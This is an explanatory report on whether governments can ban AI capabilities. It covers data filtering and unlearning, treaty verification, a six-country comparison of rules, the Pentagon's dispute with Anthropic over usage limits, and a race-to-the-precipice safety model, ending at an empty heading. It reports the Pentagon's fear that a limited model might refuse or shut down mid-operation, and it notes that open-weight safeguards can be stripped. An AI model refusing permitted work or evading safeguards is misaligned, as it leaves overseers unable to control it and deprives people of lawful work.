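# National restraints on AI development and whether governments can ban particular AI capabilities

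## What a ban on an AI capability is, and what stands in its way

A ban on an AI capability is a government rule meant to stop people from using or creating a particular ability of artificial intelligence (AI). A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Many of the abilities that worry governments are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who want to break in. A state that bans such an ability gives up something valuable, and it usually cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same. Can it still impose a ban and enforce it?

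### Four things a government can forbid

People use the word "ban" for rules that apply at different points. Some rules forbid a particular use of AI. A law against using AI to attack the systems that control a state's nuclear weapons would be one example. AI companies could keep all their models under such a law, because only the attack would be illegal.

Other rules take a product off the market. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws by which a state limits what its companies may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's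 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

A government could also regulate what a model is able to do, for example by allowing a company to build and sell a model only if the model cannot give competent help with a pathogen. Researchers have begun to create models with such gaps deliberately. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models that scored about as well as guessing on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

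Finally, a government can forbid developers to train a model. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that they define it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

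Most of the argument about bans depends on whether they cover use or development. A use ban forbids applying or selling AI for a stated purpose, but the ability still exists. A development ban is meant to prevent the ability from ever existing, by forbidding anyone to build or train a system of a stated kind. Development bans are much harder to write and keep, in good part because of how companies make AI models.

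### How a model comes by its abilities

A modern AI model acquires its abilities through training, rather than having them written line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers start with a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The finished model can hold a conversation, write software and answer graduate-level questions about chemistry.

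Developing an AI model takes processing power, which people in the field call compute. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The usual measure of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models, but the cutoff is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines them by what they can do and sets no fixed amount of compute.

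Pre-training gives a model its capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", as Rathi and Radford put it, so a general-purpose model acquires unwanted capabilities along with the wanted ones. Removing only the unwanted ones afterwards is also hard. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) attributes this to how a network stores what it has learned. Work on a vaccine and work on a more transmissible virus use the same vocabulary, and the network's early and middle layers process both kinds of request in much the same way. The processing differs mostly in the deeper layers. A network also holds far more features than it has room to keep separate, so the same units serve unrelated subjects. An engineer who alters the weights to impair a harmful ability therefore tends to impair harmless abilities that rely on the same weights.

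It is unclear how far anyone can get around this, and the results so far come from small models. Ronchetti identified the patterns of internal activity that harmless requests depend on, then allowed only weight changes that leave those patterns alone. In one model of about 4 billion weights, the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, with no loss on matching harmless requests. In another model of the same size, the share fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent.

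Rathi and Radford instead removed medical words from the data before training. Their largest filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. They used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to display any really dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats. They saw no damage to unrelated abilities, and the gap in knowledge survived 10,000 steps of retraining on biothreat material. But their models could still use such information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so an ability missing from the weights may return in the finished system. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that yields two versions of a model from a single training run, one with the dual-use abilities and one without.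 In principle, a ban could then include an exemption for certain users or purposes, such as biosecurity research.

A developer also decides who gets the weights. Some companies keep them on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. The American order of June 2026 took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch its models off. Once people have copied a model's weights, neither its developer nor a government can recall them or switch the model off. Abilities also spread by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation costs little and works even when the stronger model's weights stay secret.

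### Koonin's case against bans on development

Steven Koonin, a former US Under Secretary for Science now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes the clearest sceptical case in his June working paper *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026). He accepts that governments already regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending, medicine and policing. He argues that regulating development is different because dozens of countries pursue it, the knowledge is in the open literature, anyone can rent the compute, and no jurisdiction can decide on its own what capabilities exist. In his view, people who speak of "regulating AI" as one project rely on the feasibility of rules on use to make rules on development look workable.

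Koonin sees three obstacles to restraining development. One is verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and account for uranium, and satellites and seismometers pick up other traces, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded inspectors for periods. Biological weapons leave fewer signs, but a DNA supplier can flag an order for a dangerous sequence, and a state that vaccinates its own population before releasing an agent reveals something of its plans. In Koonin's view, AI development leaves nothing comparable. A data centre for advertising differs only in degree from one that trains language models, model weights can be sent across the world in seconds, and a determined actor needs only "a credit card and a cloud account".

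The next obstacle is self-interest. States keep agreements while compliance is easy and defect when it becomes too burdensome. Koonin's main example is the series of climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris. He expects AI agreements to fare worse because a lead in AI brings military and intelligence advantages as well as economic ones, so the temptation to defect would grow as the technology became more decisive in war. Open democracies would also comply publicly while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional, so a treaty would constrain the competitors of the states whose behaviour causes most concern.

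The last obstacle is the breadth of the benefits. For most countries, forgoing nuclear weapons meant a real but rather abstract loss. A country that forgoes AI development gives up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, and the people who object will be oncologists and farmers. Koonin thinks no administration could hold out against them indefinitely, whatever agreements it had signed. He grants that public hostility to AI in the United States is real, but says most of it concerns how companies and agencies use AI, and very little concerns whether the country should stay at the frontier.

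Koonin thinks states might still agree on narrow prohibitions where the potential harm is severe, the legitimate uses are few and some checking is feasible. His candidates are AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command and control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and autonomous weapons (those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) that lack meaningful human control. He would also consider prohibiting AI systems designed to develop or optimise biological or chemical agents autonomously, which may extend the ban on weapons design from the use of AI to its development. His template is the screening of DNA orders, and his precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". Beyond these prohibitions, he would have the United States harden its infrastructure, fund research into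 the inner workings of models, stay in the lead on AI, and require its frontier companies to open their safety records to a government body in confidence.

Koonin's colleague, the historian Niall Ferguson, disagrees. As Koonin notes, Ferguson argues in another Hoover working paper that the unconstrained race is dangerous enough to justify a US-Chinese détente built on AI arms control.

### The case that a treaty could hold

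Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in essays on its website, that states should ban the development of superintelligence. They expect it to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Because nobody knows at what point a system becomes that dangerous, they accept that the ban would have to stop almost all AI research and development. In the essay *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they point out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it on chemical weapons, so one more ban would change little in the relationship between state and citizen.

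*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* starts its discussion of verification with hardware, which comes from a supply chain with very few links. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and it depends on a 200-ton lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML produces. According to the paper, a rival would probably need more than a decade to replicate the chain. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much power as a small city, which makes them visible from orbit. Hiding one in a mountain would not help much, because by the paper's rough calculation, 200,000 chips running on diesel generators would need 20 tank trucks of fuel a day.

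Part of their disagreement with Koonin is about which systems count. His example of an undetectable project is a model of 70 billion weights on a rented cluster, while they are concerned with frontier training runs on more than 100,000 chips. They concede that the gap may close, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, and they warn that a ban gets harder to enforce with every month of delay.

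In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who expect states to defect out of self-interest are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill them and their children would have no reason to race, they argue, and would have strong reason to help enforce a treaty. A ruler who wasn't persuaded would still face a coalition of powers that had been, and they accept that the coalition might have to use military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

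In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls getting those benefits "now or never" a false choice. Biomedical research would continue under a ban, and so would narrow AI tools that speed it up.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, other MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would conclude first and other states would then join. The short version, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), centers on compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the largest runs used in 2025, and runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Owners of more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips in one cluster would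 have to move them to a monitored facility. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow applications would stay legal.

In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues (2026) write that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the draft a starting point for a world whose leaders have already accepted the danger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Oxford researchers, gives the technical case some outside support. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that verification of many international AI agreements appears possible, in some cases only after heavy investment in new equipment.

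### The steps in designing a ban

Someone who has to draft a ban, or to judge whether a proposed one can hold, needs an answer to both camps. The work divides roughly as follows:

1. Find out what other countries already forbid, and whether they forbid it to companies, to researchers or to their armed forces.
2. Estimate what a less restrained rival would gain, and how soon.
3. Check that estimate against history. Countries have restrained biology unequally for decades, and the results are on record.
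4. Define the forbidden thing closely enough that an engineer can tell in advance whether a project would break the rule.
5. Count the benefits that the ban gives up, and decide which exemptions are worth their risk.
6. Seek agreement with the states whose absence would defeat the purpose. The long negotiations over autonomous weapons are the nearest precedent within AI.
7. Work out how anyone would detect a violation.
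8. Settle what happens to a company that breaks the rule, and then what happens to a state that does.

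## How countries differ in what they forbid

Governments restrain AI at different stages, so their rules on research, training, sale and use have to be compared separately. The European Union (EU) bans some uses but does not restrict research. China requires researchers to seek approval before starting risky projects. The United States has no general federal law on AI, but its armed forces have had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. The table gives the position of six governments in early December 2026.

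| | Stage restrained | Binding? | Main exemptions | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Sale and use | Yes | Research before sale; military and national-security systems | Outside the AI Act; each member state decides |
| China | Research, development and public release | Yes, though the review rules are still "trial" measures | Low-risk projects get a lighter review; some registered services skip the outside experts | A military body co-issued the 2023 rules; the 2026 rules do not mention the armed forces |
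| United States | Federal: case by case, for instance through export controls. California and New York: safety duties for frontier developers | State laws bind companies; presidential orders bind federal agencies | Most state duties spare smaller developers | Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons; no ban |
| United Kingdom | Mostly use | Existing laws bind; the AI principles do not | No general list | Ministry of Defence rules require human oversight |
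| India | Mostly use | Existing laws bind; the AI guidelines do not | The government may exempt its own agencies from data-protection law | A framework for evaluating military AI |
| Israel | Mostly use, sector by sector | Existing laws bind; the AI policy does not | No general list | The army's own procedures and the law of war |

None of these rules bans companies outright from training a general-purpose model because of what it could do. China comes closest, since a committee there can refuse a project. There are plenty of precedents for use bans and approval procedures, but hardly any for a ban on development.

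### The EU bans uses and exempts armies and laboratories

Eight practices have been illegal in the EU since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use AI that does any of the following:

- manipulates people through deception or techniques they cannot perceive, where this is likely to do significant harm
- exploits people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to do such harm
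- scores people on their behaviour or character, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life
- predicts that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- builds facial-recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
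- sorts people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifies people at a distance, in real time, in public places for the police.

Several of these bans have exceptions. Police may still use live identification to look for abduction victims, stop a terrorist attack or find people suspected of certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Software may still help an officer assess a suspect if the assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that every case needs its own assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are meant to help with these assessments but are not binding.

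All eight bans apply to selling, deploying or using a system. A European company could apparently build an emotion-reading system for offices abroad without breaking the law, if it never supplied the system in the EU. The act also exempts AI made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on any system before it reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Its ban on live identification therefore applies to police forces but not to intelligence services working on national security, and the act does not regulate autonomous weapons. The exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

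Besides its bans, the act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets credit. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to trouble producing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Many systems that reach the market before the new dates will be exempt unless their makers substantially modify them later. The same amendment added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent.

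### China reviews research before it starts

Chinese rules apply much earlier in an AI system's life. Ten government departments, among them the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adopted rules on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. The rules cover research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides a full unofficial translation.

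Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up ethics committees. A project leader applies to the committee with a plan covering the algorithms, data, funding and expected users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members meet to consider whether the project benefits society and treats people fairly, whether users can control the system, how well it can be explained, whether records make it possible to trace responsibility, and how it protects privacy. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, demand changes or refuse. It reviews approved projects generally at least once a year, and may suspend or end them. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire an outside service centre.

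For some projects the committee's approval is only a first stage, and a panel of outside experts convened by the government must examine the case as well. The list has three entries:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

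Reviewers return to these projects about every six months, and the ministries can change the list.

All three entries come almost word for word from the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). The other four entries on that older list concern synthetic species, human stem cells in animal embryos, changes to human germ cells and invasive brain implants. China put some AI research under the same procedure as its most sensitive biology. The 2023 rules require two-thirds of the expert panel to agree before a project on the list can go ahead. They also tell the panel to consider the needs of technology development and the actual state of Chinese science, so the experts can approve a risky project because the country needs it.

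*(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the American research centre CSET's translation of an earlier draft of the rules, summarises the purpose of these reviews as protecting human life and the social order led by the Communist Party. The rules themselves do not mention the Party, but they refer to public order and to obeying the constitution, which since 2018 has described Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. The text does not distinguish fraud and panic from dissent, so an expert examining a model that can sway opinion could be concerned with either.

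The reviews have two weaknesses. The first reviewer belongs to the organisation that wants to do the work, although the rules require the reviewer to be independent. Also, services that already have to register under China's rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media can skip the expert panel if the registration covers ethics. This exemption could well cover many of the consumer chatbots that most influence public opinion, which would then answer to a different regulator.

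It is unclear how far China's 2023 and 2026 rules apply to its armed forces. The science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 rules, so those rules probably cover at least some military research. The 2026 rules put civilian ministries and provincial governments in charge of supervision. Neither text deals with the use of AI weapons in war.

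### The United States: presidential orders, state laws and a Pentagon directive

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, and a few days later told agencies to undo any measures under it that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. On 2 June 2026 he added a framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, which Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes as voluntary.

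Ten days later, an export-control order took Anthropic's newest models offline. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, a president who wants to stop a model has to improvise with powers designed for something else, and companies cannot tell in advance what will trigger them. The United States can therefore act very abruptly, but it has few general rules to restrain AI the rest of the time.

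California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require similar incident reports within 72 hours. These laws address development more directly than the EU's eight bans, but they mostly require disclosure, and a company that publishes its plans and reports its incidents may continue training.

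U.S. policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. The main text is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. Some categories are exempt from this approval, including certain defensive systems that a human supervises, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need.

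On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews from then on. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Within a week of the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to the defence secretary, asking what would protect troops and allies if a hurried revision shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for revising the definition of autonomy to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike, because looking only at the drone misses where the decisions happen. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up a command to use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials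 are working to tight deadlines on the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought over who may restrain military AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion for the events that followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain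 risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

Anthropic held that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon feared that a model with built-in limits might refuse or shut down in the middle of an operation. They fundamentally disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon thought a supplier could ask for no limits beyond the law. But American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, so allowing "any lawful use" removes the only prohibition on them, which is the supplier's.

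Courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, which he made under different laws and the company challenged in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She found the Pentagon's conduct inconsistent with real fear of sabotage, since it had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that "overly constrained AI models" could cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic, which puts its losses in the billions of dollars, asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and had no answer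 by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because that court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

The June memorandum has made the Pentagon's position general policy, whatever the courts decide. It requires national-security agencies to prevent companies from blocking, disabling or degrading AI systems that the forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although waivers of up to a year are available. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Congress may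 also set limits. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today reports on a Senate committee's attempt to write them.

The case is partly discouraging for someone designing a ban, because Anthropic's terms constrained its largest public customer only until that customer objected, and the customer could look for other suppliers. But Anthropic kept its terms even though this hurt it badly, and one judge protected its right to do so.

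### The United Kingdom, India and Israel

Britain has preferred to work through its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper gave them five principles, including safety and fairness, to apply in their own fields, and created no general list of banned AI. The armed forces have more specific rules. A 2024 Ministry of Defence policy, quoted in the Australian Army journal The Cove, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". Like the American standard, this leaves commanders to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

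India and Israel take a similar approach to civilian AI. India's guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and Israel's policy of December 2023 favours light, sector-specific rules. For military AI, India has had a framework for evaluating trustworthiness since 2024, which sets out what developers and commanders should check. Both countries have hostile neighbours and want a large technology industry, and neither has much to gain from being the first to pass a strict law.

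### What the public wants

The countries most worried about AI do not have the strictest AI laws. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries, about 28,000 of them outside the United States, for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. Americans were among the most concerned, at about 50 percent, but the United States has one of the lightest national regimes. South Koreans were the least concerned, at 16 percent, yet South Korea has had a general AI law in force since January 2026.

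Trust in government varied even more. In the same survey, 89 percent of Indians and 72 percent of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans. Perhaps people who trust their government feel less need for a written law, though a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show that.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They found that 70 percent thought AI regulation necessary, while 43 percent thought existing laws adequate. But "regulation" can mean as little as requiring a label on a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence about whether people would accept a ban on a useful capability, and even weaker about whether they would do so while a rival country kept developing it.

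### Can countries be ranked from most to least ethical?

The written rules do not fall on a single scale from careful democracies to reckless autocracies, though people discussing AI races often assume they do. China is the strictest of the six in requiring approval before risky research begins, while the EU exempts such research altogether. The EU is the strictest on police surveillance, and China's ethics reviews contain nothing like the EU's ban on live identification. In 2012 the United States publicly told its armed forces how to approve an autonomous weapon, a subject the EU's law leaves out.

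Some pairs can still be ranked by strictness. The EU restrains the civilian use of AI more than India or Israel does, and it is at least as strict on research. This kind of ranking is possible whenever one country is at least as strict as another on every question. If each country is stricter on something, the ranking depends on how much weight one gives to research, surveillance or war.

The strictness of a country's rules is also a poor measure of how ethical they are. A Chinese review that stops a tool for organising protests would count as restraint just as much as one that stops a manipulative chatbot. Democracies' rules don't protect everyone equally either. Anthropic's second red line concerned the surveillance of Americans, and the June memorandum includes a promise to respect the privacy of American citizens, so both offer foreigners much less protection.

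When planning a ban, it is more useful to compare countries one capability at a time, asking who may build it, who may use it, and which agency could block it. A state that regulates facial recognition loosely might still be a good partner for a ban on AI that designs pathogens.

### Values, interests and state capacity

A country's values seem to best explain which civilian uses it singles out. The EU's eight bans mostly concern dignity, discrimination and surveillance, and the German regulator justifies them by citing fundamental rights and "Union values". China's list of projects for expert review includes those with the power to mobilise opinion, which a one-party state has special reason to watch.

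Interests explain more about the exemptions. The EU, the United States and China differ on nearly everything else, but none has given a civilian AI regulator the power to veto a weapon. The June memorandum states the motive openly. It refers to an enduring advantage over all adversaries and criticizes competitors for using military AI with little regard for human oversight. China's instruction to weigh the needs of technological development reflects a milder form of the same concern. It probably also matters that Europe has few frontier developers, so strict rules fall largely on foreign companies, although European start-ups complain about them too.

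The American case suggests that a country's values and interests are less fixed than these explanations imply. In October 2024 the Biden administration gave its national-security agencies a list of prohibited uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum behind that list, along with its attached guidance. Both presidents invoked the same rivalry with China, and the main change was who held office. A treaty partner would have to allow for such reversals.

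State capacity has more to do with when and how a country restricts AI than with what it forbids. The EU passed duties for high-risk AI systems but delayed them because the technical standards were not ready. The US government could switch off a frontier model because the developer was an American company, which India or Israel could not have done. China can require thousands of organisations to set up committees, but outsiders have little way to tell how often those committees refuse anything.

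Even a country with the capacity to follow its written rules can depart from them in practice. Israel's army says that its officers verify targets and follow the law of war. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked people for attack early in the Gaza war. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a rule that required only human approval would have permitted all of these strikes, because a person approved each one.

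## What the less restrained country gains in a race

When a country bans an AI capability, a less cautious rival may develop it first. Fear of this can push both countries into risks that neither would take alone, which people who study technology competition call a race dynamic. How much the rival gains depends mostly on how far apart the two are in development and how badly each wants to stop the other from winning.

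### A model of two competitors

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a number *c* for how good it is at building AI. The paper calls this number "capability", but we call it "skill" because it describes the team, not its AI system. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

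After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The rival can still win by being less careful, if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than *d*. So when the leader chooses *s*, the rival can win with a safety just under *s* − *d*, and winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the rival. The rival has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

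(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. The leader accepts this risk because it would lose the race if it were more cautious. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, for example, the rival would choose just under 0.3 and win. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cut the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

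Armstrong and colleagues also average over all possible leads. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five.

### When only the leader has to be careful

Suppose the leader's government requires a safety of at least 0.8 and the rival's government requires nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* does not cover this case, so the figures below are a new calculation from its assumptions.

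The rival can now win with a safety level of just under 0.6. Winning this way is worth about 0.6 to it, compared with 0.4 if it lets the leader win, so it races to win. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to about 40 percent because the rival can win without cutting its precautions as much. The payoff to the rival, the less restrained side, triples from 0.2 to 0.6, while the leader's drops from 0.4 to 0.3.

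The result changes with the strictness of the rule:

| Minimum safety for the leader | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Rival | 0.3 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | Rival | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Rival | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A minimum of 0.4 or less changes nothing, since the leader would be that careful anyway. A minimum between 0.4 and 0.6 makes a disaster more likely than having no rule, because it is strict enough to make the leader lose the race, but the rival still has to skip many precautions to win. A minimum above 0.6 makes a disaster less likely than having no rule. So a weak unilateral restriction can be worse than either a strict one or none, at least in this model.

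A government has two big reasons not to take much comfort from the table. The first is enmity. If the leader considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the same rule of 0.8 still halves the chance of disaster, from 80 to 40 percent, but it cuts the leader's payoff from 0.2 to zero. Such a government will not accept the rule, however much safer it makes everyone else.

The second is that the rival has to respond as the model predicts, by using its new advantage to be safer. If it kept its safety at 0.2 out of habit, or because it didn't believe the leader had really slowed down, the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent. The rival has a motive to be careful only because the disaster would hit it too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, points out that the model assumes every competitor gets zero in a disaster, whoever caused it.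 That seems reasonable for an AI that nobody can control, but less so for a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon, whose failures might mostly hurt other people.

### What later models add

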